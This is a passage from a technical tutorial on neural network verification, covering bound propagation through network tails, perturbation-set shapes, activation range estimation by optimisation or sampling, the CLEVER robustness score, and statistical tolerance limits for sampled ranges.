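Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum over the box is $5 - \tfrac{10}{3} = \tfrac53$, at $a = 0$, $b = 3$. This proves that the output is positive. The method succeeds because the line that replaces the ReLU still contains $a$ and $b$. The $2a$ from the first term and the $-\tfrac43 a$ from the ReLU term combine before the verifier minimizes over $a$, so it cannot use $a = 0$ in one term and $a = 2$ in the other.

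The bound is still $\tfrac43$ below the true minimum of 3. At $(0,3)$ the pre-activation is $-6$, where the ReLU is 0 but the upper line is at $\tfrac23$. Multiplying this difference by 2 gives the whole gap.

The verifier computes the intermediate bounds by treating each neuron in the tail as an output and running the same recursion back to layer $k$. It works one layer at a time, starting with layer $k+1$, whose pre-activations are linear in $v$ and therefore have exact ranges over a box. The lines enclose the ReLU only between $l$ and $u$, so the proof depends on these ranges being correct, and sampled ranges may be wrong.

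Propagating bounds through $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each takes time of order $m^2n^3$, so starting from the middle layer takes about a quarter as long as starting from the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues bounded a full network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Minimising over a box, a ball or a polyhedron

Once the recursion has reached layer $k$, the verifier only has to minimise a linear function over $S$. If $S$ is a box with midpoint $m$ and half-widths $r$, the minimum is

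$$\Lambda^{(k)}m - |\Lambda^{(k)}|\,r + d^{(k)},$$

because the worst case moves every coordinate to the end of its interval that lowers the function. If $S$ is an L2 ball, the set of vectors within ordinary Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a centre $v_0$, the worst case moves directly against the coefficients, and the minimum is

$$\Lambda^{(k)}v_0 - \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(k)}\|_2 + d^{(k)}.$$

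Other $\ell_p$ balls work the same way, with the norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ for which $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

The shape of $S$ also affects the intermediate bounds, and therefore the slopes. For instance, the L2 ball of radius 1 around $(1,4)$ fits inside the example's box. Over this ball, $4a - 2b$ ranges over $-4 \pm \sqrt{20}$, or about $[-8.47, 0.47]$, and the upper line's slope falls from 0.167 to 0.053. The lower bound on the output is then about 3.54, close to the true minimum of $6 - \sqrt5 \approx 3.76$. Enclosing the ball in a box first would give a lower bound of $\tfrac53$ again.

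A polyhedron consists of the vectors in a box $B$ that also satisfy some linear inequalities $Gv \le e$. A linear program can find the exact minimum of the linear bound over it. A cheaper method attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to each inequality:

$$\min_{v \in S}\Lambda^{(k)}v \;\ge\; \min_{v \in B}\Big[\Lambda^{(k)}v + \lambda^{T}(Gv - e)\Big].$$

The added term is never positive on $S$, so the right-hand side is a valid lower bound for every choice of $\lambda$, and the best choice gives the same answer as the linear program. Suppose we know that $a + b \ge 4$ in the example. With $\lambda = \tfrac23$, the bracket plus the constant becomes

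$$\tfrac23a + \tfrac53b - \tfrac{10}{3} + \tfrac23(4 - a - b) = b - \tfrac23,$$

which is at least $\tfrac73$ over the box. The extra inequality has raised the bound from $\tfrac53$ to $\tfrac73$.

### Choosing the lines and splitting neurons

The lower line's slope $\alpha$ can be tuned to tighten the bounds. Zhang, Weng and colleagues set it to 1 when $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This gave certified radii up to 26% larger than those from an earlier method that required the two lines to be parallel. *Fast and Complete* optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time.

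In the two-value example, $\alpha$ makes no difference because the ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the bound uses its upper line. To improve on the lower bound of $\tfrac53$, the verifier has to split the unstable neuron. If $z \ge 0$, the output is $-6a + 5b$, and if $z \le 0$, it is $2a + b$. Each expression is at least 3 over the whole box, so one split recovers the true minimum.

The verifier usually must also use the condition that defines each branch. In the small network from earlier, one branch assumes $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ and has the margin $1.5 + x_1 - 3x_2$. Over the square $C$, this expression falls to $-0.6$ at $(0, 0.7)$, but that point violates the branch's condition. The multiplier trick accounts for the condition by subtracting $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ from the margin, for some $\beta \ge 0$. This cannot raise the margin within the branch, so the new expression's minimum over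 $C$ is a valid lower bound for the branch. With $\beta = 3$ the expression becomes $1.5 - 2x_1$, which is at least $0.3$ over $C$, and $0.3$ is the exact minimum of the margin in that branch.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) built this trick into the backward recursion. When the recursion reaches a neuron that the verifier has split, it adds $-\beta_j$ to the coefficient of $z_j$ on the branch where $z_j \ge 0$, and $+\beta_j$ on the other branch. Gradient ascent then adjusts all the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values together. This optimization can also push the bound above zero on branches whose conditions contradict each other, which lets the verifier discard them. The method runs on GPUs and was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

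Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the tail is linear on each branch and the answer is exact. If the verifier stops earlier, the smallest bound over the remaining branches is still valid. Starting from a hidden layer means the verifier splits neurons in fewer layers than it would for the full network, though a large $S$ can make more of those neurons unstable.

Other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, are harder to split. Splitting a sigmoid at zero does not make either half linear, and zero may not be the best place to split it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) takes the splitting point from a precomputed table, chosen so that the new bounding lines fit the function as closely as possible on both sides. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, branch and bound of this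 kind raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. The method also handles multiplication of two neurons, which attention layers require.

### Skip connections and several perturbed layers

In many networks, some values skip one or more layers and rejoin the computation later. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends the backward recursion to any network whose computation forms a directed acyclic graph. Before the recursion moves past a node, it processes every node that uses that node's output and adds up the coefficients they pass back.

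The two-value tail already has this structure, because $a$ feeds the output both directly and through the ReLU. The direct path contributes a coefficient of 2 and the ReLU path contributes $-2 \cdot \tfrac16 \cdot 4 = -\tfrac43$, which sum to the $\tfrac23$ we found above.

Skip connections restrict where we can cut the network, because every path from the input to the output must pass through the cut. Suppose we perturb only the ReLU's output, over $[0,2]$, and keep the direct path fixed at $a = 2$, $b = 5$. The output is then at least $9 - 4 = 5$. This bound holds for those fixed values, but the output is only 3 at $(0,3)$. A proof meant to cover all inputs in $C$ cannot hold the direct path fixed, because those inputs change it.

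One solution is to cut the network after the paths rejoin. Another is to include the values on the skip connection in $S$. Giving those values separate intervals is sound but makes $S$ larger than necessary.

The same graph method handles perturbations at several layers at once. Suppose that $v$ ranges over $S$ and that each later layer $i$ also receives an added disturbance $\delta^{(i)}$ of $\ell_p$ size at most $\varepsilon_i$. When the recursion passes layer $i$, the disturbance has the coefficients $\Lambda^{(i)}$, so in the worst case it lowers the output by $\varepsilon_i\|\Lambda^{(i)}\|_q$. The complete bound is

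$$t \;\ge\; \min_{v\in S}\Lambda^{(k)}v + d^{(k)} - \sum_{i=k+1}^{N-1}\varepsilon_i\,\|\Lambda^{(i)}\|_q.$$

The intermediate bounds must allow for the disturbances too. In the example, suppose a disturbance shifts the pre-activation $4a - 2b$ by up to 0.5 in either direction. Its range widens to $[-10.5, 2.5]$, and the upper line becomes steeper. The lower bound on the output drops from $\tfrac53$ to $\tfrac{14}{13}$ (about 1.08), while the true minimum drops from 3 to 2.

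This calculation lets every disturbance take its worst value at once, so the bound is still valid but may be looser than necessary if the real disturbances are linked. If an experimenter overwrites a later layer instead of adding to it, the new values become a separate input to the graph and no longer depend on $v$. Checking a requirement that compares the altered run with an unaltered one takes two copies of the network in the same graph.

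### A Lipschitz bound on the tail

The simplest alternative doesn't need intermediate bounds at all. If the tail is $K$-Lipschitz, then

$$t(v) \ge t(v_0) - K\,\|v - v_0\|,$$

so the output stays positive at every vector closer to $v_0$ than $t(v_0)/K$. As with the head, the product of the weight matrices' norms is a valid constant. For Euclidean distance, the right norm is the spectral norm, which is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Once $K$ is known, each new centre $v_0$ takes a single pass through the tail.

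*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different rule for the case where $K$ bounds the whole vector of class scores instead of the margin. The safe Euclidean radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt2\,K$, because an adversary can lower one score while raising the other.

On the example, this method gives a much lower bound than interval propagation. At the centre $(1,4)$ the output is 6. When $a$ and $b$ each change by up to 1, the direct path can change by 3 and the ReLU path by $2 \cdot 6 = 12$. Adding these gives $K = 15$ and a lower bound of $6 - 15 = -9$. Even the smallest valid constant for this tail, 11, raises the bound only to $-5$. The bound is this low because the Lipschitz method uses the steepest slope all the way from the centre to the edge, although the output changes that steeply only where the ReLU is active,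 which is 1/16 of the box.

The bound is usually even worse in a deeper tail, so Brau and colleagues recommend building networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1 and training them for large margins. On an ordinary trained tail, the Lipschitz bound is mainly useful as a quick first check, because failing it is very weak evidence that the tail is unsafe.

### Regions chosen from data and verified once

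Verifying a tail over a set $S$ can also save computation when there are many input regions to check. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) verifies a few hidden-layer regions, called templates, once and reuses the results. For each new input region $C$, the verifier first propagates bounds to layer $k$, which gives an enclosure $Q$ of the reachable set. If $Q$ fits inside a template $T$, then $h(C) \subseteq Q \subseteq T$, and the containment argument from the previous section completes the proof. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual, so it proves at least as much as it would without templates. The templates are mostly boxes because checking whether one box lies inside another takes only two comparisons per neuron, while the same check for general zonotopes takes too much computation.

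Fischer and colleagues tested this on patch attacks, in which an adversary may change a 2-by-2 block of pixels arbitrarily. The block can be in 729 places on a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit, and each place normally needs its own proof. For each image, the team made a template by allowing a small change to every pixel, using the largest change that the verifier could handle. They enclosed the resulting activations in a box and rescaled it to the largest size at which the remaining layers still verified.

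For one digit classifier, 94.1% of the patch regions fit inside a template at the second or third layer, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. The patch regions were not contained in the template's original input region, because a patch can change a few pixels completely. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the regions fit at the hidden layer partly because enclosures grow looser as they pass through the network and partly because the network maps similar images to similar activations.

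Templates can also be built from a training set and used on new images. For each digit, Fischer and colleagues propagated the perturbation regions of the training images to a hidden layer, grouped the enclosures that verified, and drew a box around each group. An exact solver then checked the remaining layers over every box. They merged two groups when the box around both still verified. In one version, when a box failed, they cut off the counterexample with an extra linear inequality and tried again. Finally, they widened the surviving templates by 5% at a time as long as the proof held.

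With up to 25 box templates per digit at each of two layers, 60.6% of the test images' regions fitted inside a template when pixels could change by 0.05. Allowing extra inequalities raised this to 65.2%, but the checks took longer, so plain boxes were slightly faster overall. They reduced the time for the whole test set from 292 to 241 seconds, not counting the time to create the templates.

These proofs are sound even though the templates come from data. The solver has checked the tail at every vector in the template, including those far from any training activation, and the verifier has proved that all activations from the new input region lie inside the template. Poorly chosen training images would produce fewer matches but no false proofs. Checking containment only on sampled inputs would remove this guarantee.

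The time saved depends heavily on the network. If a fraction $\rho$ of the regions match a template at layer $k$ of $N$, the verifier avoids about $\rho(N-k)/N$ of the work, minus the work of making and checking templates. In a seven-layer network, a 60% match rate at layer 2 avoids up to 43% of the work, while even a 100% match rate at layer 6 avoids at most 14%.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* why some networks have few matches in their early layers. A neuron that is unstable in a region is also unstable in any template that contains the region. When different regions have different unstable neurons, a template that covers them all has many unstable neurons, so the verifier is unlikely to prove anything about it.

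Das and colleagues tested templates on perturbations that change a few pixels arbitrarily. On a digit classifier trained against adversarial examples, one template at each of layers 2 and 3 matched only 0.5% of the regions and made verification about 9% slower. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample regions per image and uses the match rates to decide how many templates to use, if any, and at which layers. On the same network, it matched 88.7% of the regions and ran 1.17 times as fast as verification without templates. Across all their tests, it was 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed choice of layers. An unrepresentative sample could lead FastCert to choose the wrong layers, but this would only make verification slower.

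## How are activation ranges estimated?

An estimated activation range can be exact, too wide or too narrow. For example, the output of the two-value tail has a true minimum of 3. Interval propagation put the lower end of its range at $-1$ and backward linear propagation put it at $\tfrac53$. Both ranges are too wide, which only loses precision. If we instead draw 100 points $(a,b)$ uniformly from the box, the smallest output among them is about 3.34 on average. This range is too narrow, which can undermine the guarantee.

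### Exact ranges by optimisation

The ends of a neuron's exact range are the minimum and maximum of its pre-activation over $C$. A mixed-integer linear program can find both. It describes the network with linear constraints, plus one variable $p$ per unstable ReLU that must be 0 or 1:

$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le z - l(1-p), \qquad \hat z \le u\,p.$$

Setting $p = 1$ forces $\hat z = z$, and setting $p = 0$ forces $\hat z = 0$. The constraints already require a valid range $[l,u]$ for every earlier neuron. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes an algorithm that starts from wide ranges that are easy to compute, then moves forward one layer at a time, replacing each range with the exact one. The algorithm needs all the weights and a set of linear inequalities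 that define $C$. Computing an exact range is NP-hard, but a solver that runs out of time can usually still report a bound it has proved, which is valid though too wide.

Letting $p$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns each problem into an ordinary linear program, which takes much less time to solve but gives a wider range. Each neuron still requires two problems, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that even the linear version scales badly to large, deep networks. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses only the linear version, because solving the mixed-integer version soon takes more effort than the tighter ranges save later.

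The gain in precision can be large. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, compared methods on 85 problems from a handwritten-digit benchmark. The average range width was 2,028 with interval propagation, 96 with CROWN, 54 with α-CROWN and about 13 with mixed-integer optimisation. The average number of unstable neurons fell from 634 with interval propagation to 269 with α-CROWN and 102 with mixed-integer optimisation. They stopped each optimisation problem after 30 seconds, so some of the narrowest ranges are not exact. They also used 512 processor threads to handle a layer of 256 neurons. In their preferred version, each optimisation problem includes only the last few layers before the neuron and takes the ranges of earlier layers as given. This gave slightly narrower ranges than including every layer,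 probably because the solver got further with the smaller problems within the time limit.

Badilla and colleagues found a much smaller gain from using mixed-integer programs instead of linear ones. Across 96 digit classifiers, the linear programs gave bounds close to the mixed-integer ones. The worst linear bound was twice as large as its mixed-integer counterpart, in a network with ten hidden layers. They trained these networks with regularisation and then pruned them, which may explain the smaller gain. The linear programs' error grew exponentially with depth, so they suggest using the mixed-integer method only for the deepest layers.

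### Ranges that are always wide enough

Interval and linear propagation need the same knowledge of the network as exact optimisation and take far less time, but their ranges can be much too wide. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small sigmoid network whose output runs from 0.127 to 0.392. Linear relaxation gives 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider than the true range. Zhao and colleagues note that α-CROWN, which tunes the lines used in the relaxation, can at best match the linear-programming range, so any further improvement requires treating the two cases of a ReLU separately.

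Some architectures fix an activation's range regardless of the input. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, and a tanh's between $-1$ and 1. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs (Paulsen and Wang, 2022, *LinSyn*), and the product also lies between $-1$ and 1. We can bound a neuron that receives only sigmoid outputs without knowing anything about the earlier layers. Its pre-activation is at least its bias plus the sum of its negative weights, and at most its bias plus the sum of its positive weights.

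Layer normalisation also limits its outputs. It subtracts the mean of a layer's $n$ values and divides by their standard deviation, so the results sum to zero and their squares sum to at most $n$. If one result is $y$, the others sum to $-y$, and their squares sum to at least $y^2/(n-1)$. Therefore

$$y^2 + \frac{y^2}{n-1} \le n, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |y| \le \sqrt{n-1}.$$

For 768 values, the limit is about 27.7 before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. Batch normalisation gives no such limit, because in a trained network it only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another.

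These ranges take almost no computation and hold for every input, including those outside $C$, but they can be very loose. The normalised vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, while the box formed by the limits on individual coordinates has corners almost 28 times that far from the origin.

### Sampling and gradient search

The simplest way to estimate activation ranges is to run the network on many inputs and record each neuron's smallest and largest values. This requires access only to the activations, not the weights, and each pass samples every neuron. If the inputs come from $C$, the sampled range is never wider than the true range, but it is almost always narrower.

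Take the neuron $z = 4a - 2b$ from the previous section, with $a$ uniform on $[0,2]$ and $b$ uniform on $[3,5]$. Its true maximum is 2, at the corner $(2,3)$. A sample falls short of this by

$$2 - z = 4(2-a) + 2(b-3).$$

The points that fall short by at most $\delta$ form a right triangle in that corner, with sides $\delta/4$ and $\delta/2$ and therefore area $\delta^2/16$. The whole box has area 4, so a random point lands in the triangle with probability $\delta^2/64$, for $\delta$ up to 4. The largest of $n$ samples falls short by more than $\delta$ only if all $n$ miss the triangle, so its average shortfall is

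$$\int_0^\infty \Pr(\text{shortfall} > \delta)\,d\delta \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-n\delta^2/64}\,d\delta \;=\; 4\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}.$$

With 100 samples, the upper end of the sampled range is on average about 0.71 too low. The lower end is too high by the same amount, so the sampled range is on average about $[-9.29, 1.29]$, while the true range is $[-10, 2]$. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

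With more inputs, a sample is much less likely to land near the corner. Suppose a neuron sums 100 inputs, each uniform on $[-1,1]$. Its true maximum is 100, but its standard deviation is only about 5.8. The largest of 100 samples is about 14 on average, and the largest of a million is about 28. For a neuron that is linear over a box of inputs, interval arithmetic gives the exact range in one step, so there is no reason to sample.

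Gradient search looks for the extremes directly. It starts from a random input, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the neuron's value, and moves back into $C$ whenever a step leaves it. For $4a - 2b$, it reaches the corner $(2,3)$ from any starting point. It needs gradients and a separate search for each end of each neuron's range.

The search can also get stuck. For example, when we maximize $\mathrm{ReLU}(4a-2b)$, the ReLU is inactive on 15/16 of the box, where the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. There is about a 52% chance that ten random starts all fail. The estimated range is then still too narrow, and we can't tell from the search by how much.

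*Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) combines random samples with a gradient-guided search for extreme ones. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on simulated robot arms in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, estimating the set of states that each arm could reach. From the rates they measured, halving the error with uniform sampling takes about 12 times as many samples for a four-dimensional state and 65 times as many for an eight-dimensional one. The guided search reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, which is a considerable improvement, but halving the error still gets harder as the dimension grows.

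A range that is too narrow can still be useful in a sound proof. Wu and colleagues compute a narrow range by sampling or gradient search and a wide one by propagation. They choose the lines around each sigmoid to fit closely over the narrow range and remain valid over the wide one. Paulsen and Wang use samples to propose lines around an activation function, and then a solver checks that the lines enclose it. In both methods, a bad sample loosens the bounds but doesn't make the proof false.

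### Padding a sampled range

If we know how quickly the activations can change, we can widen the sampled ranges enough to cover every input in $C$. Suppose the head is $L$-Lipschitz on $C$, and $D$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/(2L)$ cover $C$. If every ball contains a sampled input, then every input in $C$ lies within $\varepsilon/L$ of a sample, so its activation vector lies within $\varepsilon$ of a sampled one. Extending each sampled range by $\varepsilon$ at both ends therefore makes the ranges contain the activations of every input in $C$.

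Random samples may leave a ball empty. If each sample lands in any given ball with a probability of at least $\Lambda$, then after $M$ samples

$$\Pr(\text{some ball is empty}) \le D\,(1-\Lambda)^M.$$

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, prove a result of this kind for the convex hull of the sampled outputs, padded by $\varepsilon$. The samples need to cover only the boundary of $C$ if every boundary point of the reachable set is the image of a boundary point of $C$. This often fails when a hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, because the reachable set then has no interior, so all of it is boundary. In that case, we can cover all of $C$, which takes more samples.

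For $z = 4a - 2b$, the extremes lie on the boundary of the box, and $L = \sqrt{20}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, 36 balls cover the perimeter, and the probability that 452 random points on it leave at least one ball empty is below 1 in 10,000. If every ball contains a point, the padded range contains $[-10,2]$ and extends no further than $[-11,3]$.

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a small network controlling a system with two state variables. With $L = 1$, 1,400 samples were enough for a padding of 0.02 and the same failure probability. The method was faster than a formal verifier and gave tighter sets, especially over many time steps. But its guarantee allows a small chance of failure and depends on a valid $L$, whereas the verifier's guarantee is certain.

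The main obstacle is the number of balls, which grows by a factor of roughly $2^d$ when $\varepsilon$ is halved with $d$ inputs. This rules out the method for an image with 784 pixels. Liu and colleagues prove that no method that must recover the shape of a reachable set from independent samples can avoid this exponential growth, even when the system changes smoothly. Estimating the range of a single neuron is less demanding, but the neuron's value can have a narrow peak anywhere in $C$, and without further knowledge, random samples have to land close to that peak to detect it.

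### CLEVER and masked gradients

If we estimate $L$ from samples, the padding may be too small for the same reason that the original range may be too small. CLEVER, which the image certificates described earlier rely on, is a 2018 attempt to correct such estimates statistically.

The local Lipschitz constant of a classifier's margin is the largest size its gradient reaches in a ball around the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, computed the gradient at 1,024 random points in the ball, kept the largest size, and repeated this 500 times. They then used extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large batches are distributed. For gradients with a finite upper limit $A$, they fitted the reverse Weibull distribution

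$$\Pr(\text{batch maximum} \le y) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{A-y}{B}\right)^{c}\,\right], \qquad y < A,$$

to the 500 maxima and took the fitted $A$ as the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by $A$, capped at the radius of the ball.

For the neuron $4a - 2b$, the triangle argument shows that the largest of $n$ samples almost exactly follows this distribution, with $A = 2$, $B = 8/\sqrt n$ and $c = 2$. Fitting the curve to the maxima of many batches could therefore recover the true maximum even though no sample reaches it. This works because the samples thin out smoothly towards the corner. If the largest values occur in a tiny separate region that no sample has hit, the batch maxima contain no information about them.

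The score is meant to be smaller than the size of any perturbation that changes the classification. For 15% to 25% of images on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target class, it exceeded the Euclidean size of a perturbation that an attack had already found. This happened for at most 4% of images on the other two ImageNet classifiers that Weng and colleagues tested. They note that the excess was fairly small, but the score is not a lower bound for those images.

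Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a more serious failure. In it, a staircase function in front of a vulnerable classifier rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The classifier remains about as vulnerable as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats it as a constant function and reports the highest possible robustness. Strictly, CLEVER doesn't apply to a staircase, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the constant finite. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost never land on them.

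Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left the input unchanged. The researchers tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the classifier look more robust.

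The reply addresses masking that the designer knows about, but not steep, narrow regions that arise from the weights themselves. Since the score doesn't show whether such a region was missed, Goodfellow's general objection stands. Padding based on a CLEVER estimate may be a reasonable guess, but it cannot support a proof. A later section examines how Marzari and colleagues apply extreme value theory to the activation ranges themselves.

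### The shape of the envelope

We have to combine the ranges into a region for the whole layer before we can use them as a perturbation set. A box treats the neurons as independent. In the small network with two inputs, the convex hull of the activation vectors that inputs in $C$ produce is a triangle with corners $(0.1, 0)$, $(1.3, 0)$ and $(0.7, 0.5)$. The table compares the smallest region of each shape that contains this triangle.

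| Shape | Numbers stored for $n$ neurons | Area in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $2n$ | 0.60 |
| Box with bounds on all differences | $n^2 + n$ | 0.475 |
| Box with bounds on all differences and sums | $2n^2$ | 0.35 |
| Zonotope with $m$ generators | $n(m+1)$ | 0.60 |
| Ellipsoid | $n(n+3)/2$ | 0.73 |
| Convex hull | can grow exponentially with $n$ | 0.30 |

Bounds on the differences between activations capture neurons that rise and fall together. Here $a_1 - a_2$ is never below 0.1, which removes one corner of the box. Removing the corner that caused the earlier false alarm still requires a bound on the sum. Storing bounds only for neighbouring neurons saves space, but it may miss the strongest relationships because the order of neurons in a layer is usually arbitrary.

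A zonotope can represent any linear relationship between neurons. Before the ReLUs, it describes the small network's reachable set exactly, with half the area of the box. The ReLUs turn the reachable set into a triangle. Because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, no zonotope containing this triangle has a smaller area than the box.

An ellipsoid uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations and contains every $v$ with $(v-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu) \le \rho^2$. The left-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the activations vary in each direction. The last step of backward propagation remains easy, because the minimum of a linear function over the ellipsoid is

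$$\Lambda^{(k)}\mu - \rho\sqrt{\Lambda^{(k)}\,\Sigma\,(\Lambda^{(k)})^T} + d^{(k)}.$$

But an ellipsoid has no flat sides, so it fits poorly where ReLUs set many activations to exactly zero. Like the ball in the earlier example, it also includes negative values. Estimating an invertible $\Sigma$ requires more samples than neurons.

All these shapes are convex, so they include the gaps between separate groups of activations. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a method that clusters the activations and draws a box around each cluster. A classifier can also have one envelope per class. The verifier has to check every box separately, and each box is estimated from fewer samples. The proofs don't cover inputs whose activations fall between the boxes.

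When the envelope comes from samples, a tighter shape also excludes the activations of more unseen inputs. In a layer with hundreds of neurons whose activations vary in many directions, the convex hull of thousands of activation vectors may contain almost no new ones. A box is less precise but much more likely to contain a new input's activations.

### Choosing a margin

Most envelopes fitted to data include a margin, usually chosen by judgement. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan extend each neuron's observed range by $\delta$ at both ends, where $\delta$ is a small constant that the user tunes. Neurons can have very different scales, so a margin set to a fixed fraction of each neuron's observed range is often more sensible than the same $\delta$ for all of them.

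Another common choice is the mean plus or minus $\kappa$ standard deviations. With $\kappa = 3$, this range covers 99.7% of a normal distribution, but activations need not follow one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the fraction of values outside the range by $1/\kappa^2$ for any distribution with a finite variance. At $\kappa = 3$ it guarantees only 89% coverage, and guaranteeing 99.7% requires a $\kappa$ of about 18.

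Neither rule measures how far an adversary can push a neuron's activation. For $4a - 2b$, three standard deviations give $[-11.7, 3.7]$, which is wider than the true range. For the sum of 100 inputs, they give about $[-17, 17]$, while the true range is $[-100, 100]$.

Correcting for the average error isn't enough either. In the worked case with 100 samples, adding the average shortfall of 0.71 to the sampled maximum still leaves it below the true maximum of 2 in about 45% of draws. To reduce that share to 1%, we would need to add about 1.7 instead. We can calculate this margin only because we know the shape of the set near its corner. For an unknown head, we can make only a weaker statement from the sample alone, about the fraction of future inputs that will fall outside the range. The next section derives it.

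Another method, which Fischer and colleagues used with their templates, is to widen an envelope as long as the tail still verifies. The resulting margin depends on what the tail tolerates, so it doesn't reflect the activations the head produces.

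## What does a range taken from samples guarantee?

A sampled range is usually too narrow, but the sample lets us bound how often the neuron's value will fall outside it on new inputs. We state this bound with two numbers, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the fraction of a stated distribution of inputs on which the neuron's value falls inside the range. Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the range achieves the stated coverage. We need both because an unlucky sample can give a range with poor coverage.

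### Tolerance limits

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how coverage, confidence and sample size are related in 1941. Suppose we record a neuron's value on $n$ independent inputs and take the largest value as the upper end of its range. Let $q$ be the value that the neuron stays below on a fraction $R$ of all inputs. The range has coverage below $R$ only if all $n$ samples fall below $q$. Each sample does so with probability $R$, so they all do with probability $R^n$, and

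$$\text{confidence (one end)} = 1 - R^n.$$

Reaching 95% coverage at 95% confidence requires at least 59 samples. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) derives the same formula for computer simulations of systems such as nuclear power plants, where each run can require a lot of computation.

A range with two ends needs more samples. Replace each value of the neuron with the fraction of the distribution that lies below it. The samples become $n$ random points on the interval from 0 to 1, which they divide into $n+1$ gaps. The gaps all follow the same distribution, and any two of them together behave like any other two. The sampled range leaves out the gap at each end. Its coverage therefore has the same distribution as the coverage of everything below the second-largest sample, which leaves out the top two gaps. That coverage is below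 $R$ only if at least $n-1$ of the points fall below $R$, so

$$\text{confidence (both ends)} = 1 - R^n - nR^{n-1}(1-R) = 1 - nR^{n-1} + (n-1)R^n.$$

Now 95% coverage at 95% confidence takes 93 samples. With 59 samples, the confidence is only 80%.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) applied Wilks's method to the outputs of neural networks, using a lemma that covers one end of a range at a time. Marzari and colleagues use the lemma's formula for ranges with two ends, which overstates their confidence. A somewhat larger sample would give the confidence they state.

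Neither formula requires us to know the distribution. Tied values, as when a ReLU outputs zero on most inputs, can only raise the coverage. But the samples must be independent of each other and of the network. Activations on training images don't qualify, because training fitted the head to those images. Successive frames of one video don't qualify either, because 59 of them may contain little more information than one.

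If a verifier proves that the tail is safe over a region with 95% coverage, the network is safe on at least 95% of inputs, with the same confidence as the coverage claim. Random testing can support the same conclusion without a verifier, because if the network failed on more than 5% of inputs, the probability of 59 random tests all passing would be below 5%. The verifier also proves safety for every activation vector in the region, including those that no tested input produced. This is useful when noise can disturb the layer, or when a run-time check can reject inputs whose activations leave the region.

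### Many neurons at once

Sampled ranges can cover each neuron well but the layer as a whole poorly. After 59 samples, a new input exceeds a given neuron's sampled maximum with probability 1/60, because each of the 60 values is equally likely to be the largest. If a layer has 1,000 independent neurons, the new input stays below every maximum with probability $(59/60)^{1000}$, or about 1 in 20 million. Real neurons are usually correlated, which raises this probability, but we rarely know by how much. Pál and Makai warn that testing dependent outputs separately can lead to wrong safety decisions.

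The simplest correction is a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To get 95% coverage at 95% confidence for 1,000 neurons together, we allow each neuron to miss 0.005% of inputs and give each a 0.005% chance of missing more. For one end of each range, this requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.00005)}{\ln(0.99995)} \approx 198{,}000$$

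samples. Covering both ends takes about 250,000. A union bound holds however the neurons depend on each other, so we can use the same inputs for all of them.

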